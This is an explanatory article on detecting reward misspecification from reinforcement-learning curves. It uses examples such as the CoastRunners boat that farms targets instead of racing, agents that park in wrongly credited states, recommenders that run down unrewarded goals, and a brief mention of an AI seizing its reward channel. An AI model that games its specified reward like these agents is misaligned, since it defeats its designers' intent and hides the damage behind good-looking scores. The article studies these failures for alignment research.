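# Detecting reward misspecification from learning curves

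## What do a learning curve and a misspecified reward mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Somebody has to decide what earns reward, and the best-known case of that decision going wrong is in a boat-racing game.

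*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a misspecified reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being knocked over. It circled there, timing each lap to hit the targets as they reappeared, while catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the track. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players' and higher than it could have achieved by finishing the course normally.

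The points are the *specified reward*, which the agent is trained on. The *true reward* is the score that would express what the designers wanted, and usually nobody measures it during training. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) defined this difference formally in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their first example was the boat, which they noted lost every race. Let $\dot{R}(s)$ be the true reward in situation $s$. The agent receives $\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$, where $C_s$ is a "corruption function" that may alter the number differently in each situation. $C_s$ changes nothing on most of the track, but in the lagoon it turns a true reward of zero into a high one. This error is worse than ordinary noise because it has the same sign on every lap. Most reinforcement learning methods can tolerate random errors, which cancel over many trials.

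Google DeepMind (2020) later explained that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. The agent successfully learned the task that this reward defined, so a graph of its score would have looked like a success.

### States, policies, returns and values

The definitions here follow *Part 1* of Spinning Up, OpenAI's introductory course. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. In the boat game, it includes where every boat is and how long until each missing target reappears. An *observation* is the information about the state that the agent receives, which may be incomplete. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as steering left. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may include some randomness. An *episode* is one play-through from start to finish.

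The *return* is the total reward over an episode, either as a plain sum, $r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T$, or as a discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the agent follows a given policy. An *action-value function* gives the expected return if the agent takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy.

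A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the starting conditions and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process has only one reward function, which in training is the specified reward, so the true reward is not part of the problem the algorithm solves.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and a designer who confuses them can misspecify the reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses chess to explain the difference. A sound reward for chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen has value because she helps the player win, but it earns no reward. A designer who rewards the agent for keeping her treats a means of winning as a goal in itself.

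Crediting an agent for something useful, such as having a queen, can do harm, as Van Roy shows with a three-state example. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance per step of leaving the common state. A full circuit then takes about 102 steps and earns about 0.19 of true reward per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. The circuit now earns about 0.21 of specified reward per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state forever earns 1. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Although the credit is only a twentieth of the goal's worth, this agent's learning curve would settle nearly five times higher than that of an agent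 that keeps completing the circuit.

### What a learning curve averages

A learning curve plots the agent's specified reward, usually as the return per episode, against the amount of training. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, plot one for a simple agent in a maze. The agent earns 1 on reaching the exit and nothing before, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, so quicker exits give returns closer to 1. The curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent happened to find the exit early. It then stays at zero through one very long episode and later climbs to between 0.84 and 0.86, which corresponds to reaching the exit in 15 to 17 steps, close to the best possible.

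Thirty agents running the same algorithm in the same maze can produce widely different learning curves, because each starts differently and gathers different experience, so researchers commonly plot the mean over many runs. Software also averages within a run. By default, the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3 reports the mean return over 100 episodes, according to its *Logger* documentation page. For language models, Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* lists the mean total reward across all trajectories in a training iteration. Patterson and colleagues note that the resulting curve typically rises steeply at first and then plateaus.

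The maze also shows that a reader needs to know the reward rule to interpret a learning curve. The curve shows only the return, and the reader must use the rule to work out that a return of 0.85 means about sixteen steps.

Three other plots resemble a learning curve closely enough to cause confusion.

A *loss curve* tracks the quantity that the training algorithm minimises. In much of machine learning, a falling loss means improving performance, but this doesn't hold for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that led to high returns. OpenAI's *Part 3* of the same course warns that the loss in these methods "doesn't measure performance" and can fall on a given batch of data while the policy gets much worse. A value function's loss measures how far the predicted returns lie from the observed ones, so it can be low even when the returns are poor. In a sample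 log from Stable-Baselines3, the value function explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in returns while the mean training return is −227. These returns are also calculated from the specified reward, so an accurate value function for the boat would predict a high score in the lagoon.

An *evaluation curve* comes from pausing training at intervals and running the frozen policy in fresh copies of the environment. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, contrast this with the online return, which counts the rewards the agent collects while it is still learning and exploring. For two common algorithms, they found the evaluation curve smoother and higher because the frozen policy makes no exploratory moves. They argue that online return is usually the better measure for an agent that learns while deployed.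 For example, a program that learns while dosing chemicals at a water treatment plant can do real damage with its experiments, and an evaluation of the frozen policy would leave that damage out.

Held-out evaluation checks whether the policy works outside the episodes that shaped it, but it does not check the reward if the same reward also scores the new episodes. With its policy frozen, the CoastRunners boat would head for the lagoon again in a new race and score just as well. Checking the reward requires a different measurement. Stable-Baselines3 can log a success rate next to the reward, but only if someone has programmed the environment to report success. In CoastRunners, a flag for finishing the race would have exposed the problem at once, and it would have been a piece of the true reward, which the learning curve does not contain.

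A *plot against model size* puts the number of parameters on the horizontal axis, and each point is a separately trained agent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) presents most of its results this way, with specified and true reward side by side. A sudden drop in such a plot means that larger agents ended up behaving differently from smaller ones. Someone watching a single training run would not have seen this drop, which affects how much the paper's experiments can show about learning curves.

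### Two meanings of "value learning"

The phrase "value learning" names two different activities, and both can rest on a wrong reward.

In reinforcement learning, value learning means estimating a value function from a supplied reward that is taken as given. "Value" here means expected return. In Q-learning, the standard example, a *value-based agent* estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

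In the literature on AI alignment, value learning usually means finding out what people value. Everitt and colleagues use the term for a family of methods that includes inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent watches a person act and works out which reward would explain the behaviour, and learning from stories. An agent of this sort is a *reward-learning agent*. Van Roy describes the common version that uses human choices. A person sees two stretches of behaviour, $h$ and $h'$, and picks the better. The method assumes that the probability of choosing $h$ is

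$$p(h, h') = \sigma\big(G(h) - G(h')\big),$$

where $G$ is the sum of the unknown rewards along each stretch and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to many choices yields a reward function, and the agent then trains on that function in the usual way.

The inferred reward then serves as the specified reward, and it can be wrong like any other. People often prefer a stretch of behaviour for where it leads, while the formula counts only what happens during it. Van Roy cites an experiment on the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent trained on people's choices stalled at the top of the ladder. It had the same fault as the parked agent in the three-state example, except that the misplaced reward came from the data rather than from a designer.

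A reward-learning agent often contains a value-based agent, which computes its value estimates from the inferred reward. The two can fail separately, so the value estimates may be excellent even when the inferred reward is bad. A learning curve for the combined system plots the inferred reward.

### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds, and illustrate each with road traffic.

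- *Wrong weights* ("misweighting"). The true reward counts both commuting time and acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. The specified reward counts both as well, but penalises acceleration too lightly.
- *Wrong concept* ("ontological" misspecification). The designers want less congestion. One could measure that by average commuting time or by average speed, and the two can come apart: cars held back for ever at a slip road spare the rest from slowing down.
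- *Wrong scope*. Monitoring speed on every road costs too much, so the city monitors only the highways. Traffic on the highways speeds up as the congestion moves to local streets.

The boat is an example of the wrong concept, because its reward measured points instead of racing. Van Roy's intermediate state is harder to classify. One could call it a wrong weight, since the designer rewarded a state that should have been penalized, but the error came from confusion about what the weight was for.

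Not every difference between the two rewards is harmful. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards, and the true reward fell under five of them. Some differences cannot cause harm. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the ranking of policies stays the same, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. *Reward misspecification* therefore has to mean a difference that changes which behaviour counts as better. Multiplying by ten does make the learning curve ten times as tall. Curves can therefore look quite different even when the ranking of policies is the same, and their heights are not comparable between rewards.

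### What the observer has to decide

Can someone who sees only a learning curve tell whether the reward is misspecified better than they could have guessed before seeing the curve? They have no video of the agent, log of its actions, text of the reward function, or scores from human players.

The prior guess needs spelling out. If experience suggests that one reward in five is faulty, an observer who has not yet looked at the curve should put the chance at 20 per cent. The curve is evidence only if seeing it should move that figure. In terms of odds,

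$$\frac{P(\text{misspecified} \mid \text{curve})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{curve})} = \frac{P(\text{curve} \mid \text{misspecified})}{P(\text{curve} \mid \text{correct})} \times \frac{P(\text{misspecified})}{P(\text{correct})}.$$

The curve changes the observer's estimate only through the middle fraction. If a curve of this shape is just as likely under a faulty reward as under a sound one, that fraction equals 1 and the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

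Learning curves can show that an agent has not learned, or has stopped learning. Vandergrift and colleagues plot one whose online return deteriorates as training goes on, and a reader can see that something went wrong without knowing the true reward. A curve that rises and settles as it should is harder to interpret. An agent trained on wins and losses at chess can produce one, but so can the boat in the CoastRunners lagoon, whose reward was misspecified. Adding human scores to the plot would not separate the two cases without further knowledge, because beating people is the aim in chess but was a symptom of the misspecified reward in CoastRunners.

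Everitt and colleagues proved a related result, that no agent can reliably learn the true reward from the rewards it receives if there is no limit on how those rewards can be corrupted. An outside observer has less data than the agent, because a learning curve shows only an average of those rewards, but may know more about how people come to write bad reward functions.

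## Why does a value-based agent converge on whatever reward it is given?

Under certain conditions, Q-learning provably finds the policy that is best under the reward the agent receives. Watkins outlined the proof in his 1989 thesis, and Watkins and Dayan (1992) gave it in full in *Q-Learning*.

The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each state $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move from $s$ to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent changes one entry:

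$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

The square bracket contains a fresh estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, an old entry of 5 and a fresh estimate of 8 give a new entry of 5.3.

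According to the theorem, the table converges with probability 1 to $Q^*$, the only solution of the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q^*(s',b),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. An agent that chooses its actions by $Q^*$ acts optimally.

### What each condition does in the proof

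Watkins and Dayan prove the theorem with an imaginary card game. Each experience gets a card that records the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards form a deck with the oldest near the bottom, and the bottom card holds the agent's initial guesses. To take action $a$ in state $s$, a player searches from the top for a card that matches both, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the older cards. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial guess, and the game ends.

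The entries in the agent's table after $n$ experiences are exactly the optimal values of this game with $n$ cards. As the deck grows, the rewards and transitions in the game approach those of the real environment, so the game's optimal values approach the environment's. Each condition of the theorem supports a step in this argument.

- *Finitely many states and actions, stored in a table.* An entry moves only when the agent tries that state and action, so the evidence for one pair never disturbs the entry for another.
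- *Every pair tried infinitely often.* If the deck holds no card for a pair, the player falls straight through to the initial guess. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the next condition already implies this one, because step sizes of at most 1 can only add up to infinity over infinitely many tries.
- *Step sizes whose sum diverges.* The chance of tossing tails on every matching card is $\prod_i (1-\alpha_i)$, which shrinks to zero only if $\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty$. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the product stays near 0.29, and the initial guess would keep 29 per cent of the weight for ever.
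- *Step sizes whose squares have a finite sum.* Each update lets in some of the noise in the reward, with a variance proportional to $\alpha^2$. If those variances have a finite sum, the noise averages out. A constant step size of 0.1 breaks the condition. In a one-step task the entry would then wander round its target for ever, with a standard deviation about 0.23 times that of the noise.
- *Bounded rewards.* If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, no return exceeds $R/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the damage from unlucky stretches of the card game.

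A second line of proof uses stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that home in on an answer through noisy measurements. Tsitsiklis took this approach, as did Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. They subtract $Q^*$ from both sides of the update and follow the error that remains. The fresh estimate misses its target by

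$$F = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q^*(s,a).$$

Now take the average of $F$. Since $Q^*(s,a)$ contains the same mean reward $\bar r(s,a)$, the two rewards cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[F] = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big[\max_b Q(s',b) - \max_b Q^*(s',b)\Big].$$

On average, then, the new estimate is wrong by at most $\gamma$ times the largest current error in the table. Repeated updates shrink the errors towards zero, and the step-size conditions ensure that the noise averages out. This proof only requires the reward to have finite variance, so it also covers Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

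The agent converges on whatever reward it receives because the reward cancels out of the equation for the average error. The reward remains only in $Q^*$, the values the table converges to. Replacing the true reward with a different one, $\hat r$, changes those values to $\hat Q^*$, but every line of the proof still holds because no condition requires the reward to match anything outside the training problem.

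Convergence is unlikely to depend on an unstated assumption that rules out bad rewards. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) wrote the convergence proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, partly because published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious gaps. The checked theorem covers finite problems, a fixed rule for choosing actions during training and a particular family of shrinking step sizes. The reward can be any function from states and actions to real numbers.

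### Two routes

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a short route and a long one. The short route earns an average reward of 8 and the long route 6, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The short route also breaks something worth 5, but the designer left this damage out of the reward. The short route's true value is therefore 3, which is 3 less than the long route's.

The episode ends after one choice, so there is no next state to value. With a step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th try, the Q-learning update reduces to an average of the rewards so far, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

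| Tries of each route | Standard error of the short route's estimate | Expected distance from its true value | Chance that the long route looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 in 100 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 5 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 | practically none |

After 10,000 tries, the estimate almost certainly lies between 7.96 and 8.04. That is about 500 standard errors from the correct value, and more data will only bring the estimate closer to the wrong one. Learning also makes the agent's choice worse. After one try of each route, it would still prefer the better route by chance about 8% of the time, but after ten tries of each it almost never would.

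Suppose the agent starts by choosing at random and later takes the route with the higher estimate, but still picks at random in one episode out of ten. Its average specified reward rises from 7 to 7.9, while its average true reward falls from 4.5 to 3.15. The learning curve shows a modest improvement and then a plateau, just as it would if the short route broke nothing.

The error grows in a longer task. If the agent faces this choice at every step forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$, it learns a value of 800 for always taking the short route, but the true value is 300. Always taking the long route is worth 600.

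### What a falling Bellman error measures

Someone following a value-based agent may also have a plot of its *Bellman error*. For an agent with policy $\pi$, this is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation,

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes next. As the error falls, the agent's estimates come to agree with one another and with the rewards it receives. In the two-route example, an estimate of 8 for the short route has a Bellman error of exactly zero. Had the reward included the breakage, the same estimate would have an error of 5.

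Even the specified reward gives this measure only a loose hold on accuracy. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compared the Bellman error with the *value error* $\Delta$, the distance between an estimate and the policy's actual value under the reward supplied. The two obey

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big],$$

so errors in the same direction cancel. If every estimate is 100 too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bellman error is only 1. Estimates that miss by 1 in random directions have an average Bellman error of the same size. In general, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 at this discount is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

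When the data is missing transitions, a low Bellman error is even weaker evidence that an agent's values are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no reward anywhere, so every correct value is zero. The dataset contains only the move from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent could value the first state at 99 and the second at 100 and still have zero Bellman error on the dataset, because 99 equals 0.99 times 100.

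They found the same problem in standard benchmarks. They trained value functions on a million transitions collected with the policy under evaluation, using three methods: minimising the Bellman error directly, fitted Q-evaluation (an iterative method), and fitting the observed returns. Direct minimisation gave the lowest Bellman error, as expected, but a higher value error than fitted Q-evaluation. When the data came from a different policy, direct minimisation reached a Bellman error near zero while the value error stayed large.

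A table with zero Bellman error for every state and action contains the correct values under the specified reward. The two-route agent is an example of this best case. Its estimate of 8 is correct under the specified reward but 5 too high under the reward the designer intended.

A plot of sampled errors can mislead in the other direction, because noise in the environment can by itself keep the loss above zero. A program that does not know the transition probabilities has to compare its estimate with one observed reward and next state at a time, which gives the *temporal-difference error*. In the two-route example, the mean square of this error levels off at 1, the variance of the noise, even when the estimate is perfect.

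### When the table gives way to a function

Most interesting problems have too many states to store value estimates in a table, so agents compute them from a function with adjustable weights, such as a neural network. Adjusting the weights for one state also changes the estimates for others. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

The simplest case is a linear function, $Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \psi(s,a)$, where $\psi$ lists features of the state and action and $\theta$ holds the weights. This function usually has too few weights to satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so the agent instead looks for weights at which the average update is zero. These weights solve the *projected* Bellman equation.

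In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) first consider a single weight and an agent that explores by a fixed rule. Depending on the features and the costs (they minimise costs where others maximise rewards), the equation may have one solution, two or none. If it has none, the weight cannot converge. If it has two, a weight that starts below the lower solution diverges to minus infinity.

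Meyn had shown earlier that if the agent mostly follows its current estimates while training, with a suitable amount of randomness, the weights stay bounded and at least one solution exists. Mehta and Meyn show that the solution may not be unique. Their example has two states, two actions and two features. One feature is the correct $Q^*$, so the agent could represent the right answer exactly, but there are still two stable solutions. They ran the algorithm 500 times for 5,000 steps each, from a starting point chosen to send roughly half the runs to each solution. The transition probabilities and costs they print imply a long-run cost from the first state of about 2.9 under the optimal policy and about 6.6 under the policy at the other solution. Minimising the mean-square Bellman error does not remove the problem, because that error also has two local minima in the same example.

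Some methods restore convergence by restricting the approximating function. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) designs the approximation so that errors shrink. It analyzes convergence to a fixed point separately from that point's closeness to $Q^*$, because convergence does not guarantee closeness.

An agent can even settle on the worst policy available to it. Young and Sutton (2020) give an example small enough to check by hand in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. The agent starts at A and goes left through B and D or right through C and E. The left path gives rewards of 0, then 1, then −1, for a total of 0. The right path gives 0, then −1, then 3, for a total of 2. The approximate value function uses one estimate for both B and E, and another for both C and D.

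If the agent currently goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. Because C shares its estimate with D, the agent values the right path at −1 and stays on the left. If it currently goes right, it learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. Because B shares its estimate with E, the agent values the left path at 3 and switches to it. Either way, it ends up going left and earning 0, and its estimates for the states it visits are then exactly correct.

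Young and Sutton get a different failure by rearranging the rewards along the two paths while keeping the totals at 0 and 2. Each path then looks better whenever the agent is on the other one, so the agent's return alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

Nothing is wrong with the reward in any of these examples. When a learning curve settles too low, swings back and forth or differs sharply between runs, the cause may be the function that stores the estimates. The reward does affect which failure occurs, as the rearranged paths show, but this depends on how well the reward suits the agent's features, not on whether it matches what the designer wants. A misspecified reward can be easier to learn than the intended one. In CoastRunners, hitting targets gives reward throughout the course, while a reward for finishing would arrive only at the end.

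### Turner's objection

Even when values are stored in a table, the theorem assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that this may seem a strong condition, but added that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, bases an objection on this condition in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

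Turner considers an enormously rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that spreads values back through every state would eventually send a person across the world to take it. People do not do this because they have never tried the drug, so their brains have never reinforced seeking it. An AI system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody will build a general-purpose agent that explores that way. Turner concludes that the convergence theorems do not apply to general-purpose agents, even in spirit.

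Turner proposes seeing reward as something that strengthens whatever led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot gets better at putting rubbish away. It may later work out that pressing the button would produce reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to act for that reason. He therefore doubts that trained agents will mainly pursue reward for its own sake. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment. This excludes Q-learning, although the point about exploration also applies to it.

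In the comments under Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that incomplete exploration would plausibly teach an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found Turner's account plausible if reward and task agree almost perfectly except in rare cases, such as the AI seizing control of the reward. He found it less plausible if small differences turn up all the time, because an agent trained on human ratings could then almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will reward.

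Steve Byrnes agreed that this holds, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training, such as regularisation, can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Richard Ngo added that agents may acquire goals other than reward before they converge, even if they do not deliberately avoid exploring.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the error in the reward lies. Turner's button is somewhere the agent has never been. The breakage on the short route happens on every trip, so an agent that tries both routes a few times will come to prefer the wrong one, even without infinite exploration. The boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon in an ordinary training run. Christiano and Finnveden seem to have the stronger argument for common errors like these, where the theorem predicts the agent's behavior fairly well, but it predicts poorly when the errors are in remote states.

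The curve reaches the same height whichever side is right about the agent's motives, because an agent that takes the short route out of habit earns the same 8 as one that takes it for the reward.

An agent that explores too little can settle on the worse route. Suppose the two-route agent starts with both estimates at zero, picks its first route by tossing a coin, and from then on always takes the route with the higher estimate. If it starts with the long route, it earns about 6, which is higher than its estimate of zero for the short route, so it never tries the short route. If it starts with the short route, it earns about 8 and stays there. Half of such agents produce a flat curve at 6 and half a flat curve at 8, so a plateau does not prove that the agent has found the best policy even for the specified reward.

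The agent that breaks nothing has the lower curve. Mehta and Meyn sensibly advise that, when convergence is not guaranteed, one should train several times and keep the run that performs best. If the specified reward is the only measure of performance, following that advice means keeping the agent that takes the short route.

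## How do factors missing from the reward make a converged agent fail?

A factor that matters to the designers can be missing in three ways. The agent may observe it but earn no reward for protecting it. It may be hidden from the agent, so that situations that call for different actions look the same. Or it may stay constant throughout training and vary only after deployment. An unrewarded or hidden factor can cause harm during training, while the learning curve is still rising. A factor that never varied in training causes harm only after deployment, so even a plot of the true reward during training would look fine.

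### The agent can see it but earns nothing for it

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that can change everything people care about but is rewarded for only some of it. The world has $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and people's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum, $b_i$. The attributes also share a limit, $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. The reward depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent keeps changing the world until this reward is as high as the limit allows.

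If the process settles, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose the agent has settled while one of them is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave room under the shared limit for the agent to raise a rewarded one. That would increase the specified reward, so the agent had not settled.

This argument depends on the shared limit, because the agent gains by lowering an unrewarded attribute only if doing so frees something that the rewarded attributes could use.

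Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and keeps the two values in each pair equal as it improves.

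| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Specified reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The specified reward rises with each row of the table, but the true reward peaks at 20 and then falls. Between the last two rows, the specified reward rises by only 1 per cent, which would look like a plateau on a learning curve, while the true reward falls by almost 12 per cent. An agent whose training stopped early, at the second row, would have done the task well.

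The loss in this example is limited. The sum of squares satisfies the model's assumptions only while the attributes are zero or more, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition, under some further assumptions about the shape of $U$ and $C$. The second condition is that at least one unrewarded attribute has a low enough minimum.

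The harm from omitting an attribute depends on the true utility function, as an example with two attributes shows. Suppose $s_1 + s_2$ can be at most 0, the reward counts only $s_1$, and $s_2$ can fall as low as −10. If both attributes start at zero, the agent ends at $s_1 = 10$ and $s_2 = -10$. If utility is the plain sum, it is 0 before and after, so the omission does no harm. If utility is $-e^{-s_1} - e^{-s_2}$, so that each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, it falls from −2 to about −22,000. The specified reward and the learning curve are the same in both cases.

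### A small credit in the wrong place

In the recommendation example, the harm builds up gradually during training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an environment where a very small error in the reward produces the worst possible policy. The environment is the general form of Van Roy's three-state circuit. The goal is worth $M$, and the agent earns 0 in the common state, which it has a chance $\epsilon$ of leaving at each step. The error is again to give the intermediate state a small positive reward instead of −1, which omits the penalty for being there.

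How small can the credit be and still do harm? Call it $c$. An agent that keeps completing the circuit averages $\epsilon(c + M)/(1 + 2\epsilon)$ of specified reward per step, while one that parks in the intermediate state averages $c$. Parking pays better once

$$c > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, the tipping point is about 0.198, or 1 per cent of the goal's worth. Making the goal harder to revisit lowers the tipping point further.

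With a credit of 0.19, the agent completes the circuit and its learning curve settles at about 0.198. With a credit of 0.21, it parks and the curve settles at 0.21, but the true reward per step drops from about 0.19 to −1. So two plateaus that differ by about 0.01 can correspond to the best and worst policies in true reward.

Marklund and colleagues state the error more generally as a mixture of reward and value. A specified reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

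$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed amount of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ will make the best policy by $\hat r$ the worst by $r$. Their proof uses $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, but these conditions are much stricter than necessary. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, a mixture of about 94 per cent true reward and 6 per cent value is already past the tipping point.

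Conflation in rewards learned from people can be much higher than 6 per cent. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and choose by where each one leads. The usual method wrongly treats their choices as judgements of immediate reward, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge. Given enough data, and comparisons that link all the states, it recovers $V_*$ plus a constant, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$). In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 1/100$, the agent then parks whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01, which is barely more than the penalty for passing through the intermediate state.

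Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make their environment so sensitive:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and are easy to visit often, but give rewards well below average.

They suggest that an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might work under similar conditions. Exposure therapy asks the patient to resist a compulsion for, say, a minute, and then for longer. If the reward credits each short success, and a cured patient leaves, the therapist could earn more by repeating short exercises forever. This case is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state environment. Still, designers can look for the two properties, neither of which is visible in a learning curve.

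### The agent cannot see it

When a factor is hidden from the agent, the agent has incomplete information about the state. The effect on the learning curve depends on whether the reward includes that factor.

For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can run at full power, which removes 10 points' worth of dust a day, or at half power, which removes 6 points' worth. On half of all days, a baby is asleep next door. Full power wakes the baby, which does 10 points of harm.

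If the reward counts only dust, the robot learns to run at full power every day. Its learning curve settles at 10, but its true reward averages 5. Adding a microphone would make no difference, because the reward doesn't depend on sound.

Now suppose the reward subtracts 10 for waking the baby, but the robot has no microphone. Full power earns 10 on some days and 0 on others, an average of 5, and the robot cannot detect why the reward varies. It therefore settles on half power, which earns 6. With a microphone, it could match its power to the day and average 8.

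The three curves level off at 10, 6 and 8, and the robot that wakes the baby has the highest. The robot without a microphone has a correct reward and does as well as it can, but it scores 2 points less than it could with better information. Its curve levels off normally, so only someone who knew that 8 was possible would notice the shortfall. Daily scores would vary more while the robot was still trying full power, but a learning curve averages most of that away, and a noisy environment could produce the same variation.

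In both versions the failure is present during training. In longer tasks, a hidden factor can also disrupt convergence. If the baby's naps followed a pattern over several days, today's observation would not be enough to predict tomorrow's, so the robot's observations would not meet the Markov condition required by the Q-learning convergence theorem.

People who supply the reward may see the hidden factor even when the agent doesn't. Van Roy notes that an agent builds its state from its observations by some rule, while a person watching may track the situation by a different rule and judge the behaviour accordingly. A method that learns rewards from this person must then infer both which states the person has in mind and how much each is worth. If the agent's states leave out what the person is responding to, no reward defined on those states can reproduce the person's judgements exactly.

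### It never varied in training

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with lava. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps that are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so she never sets a penalty for it. The robot is later used on maps that are 5 per cent lava, and if it optimizes her reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

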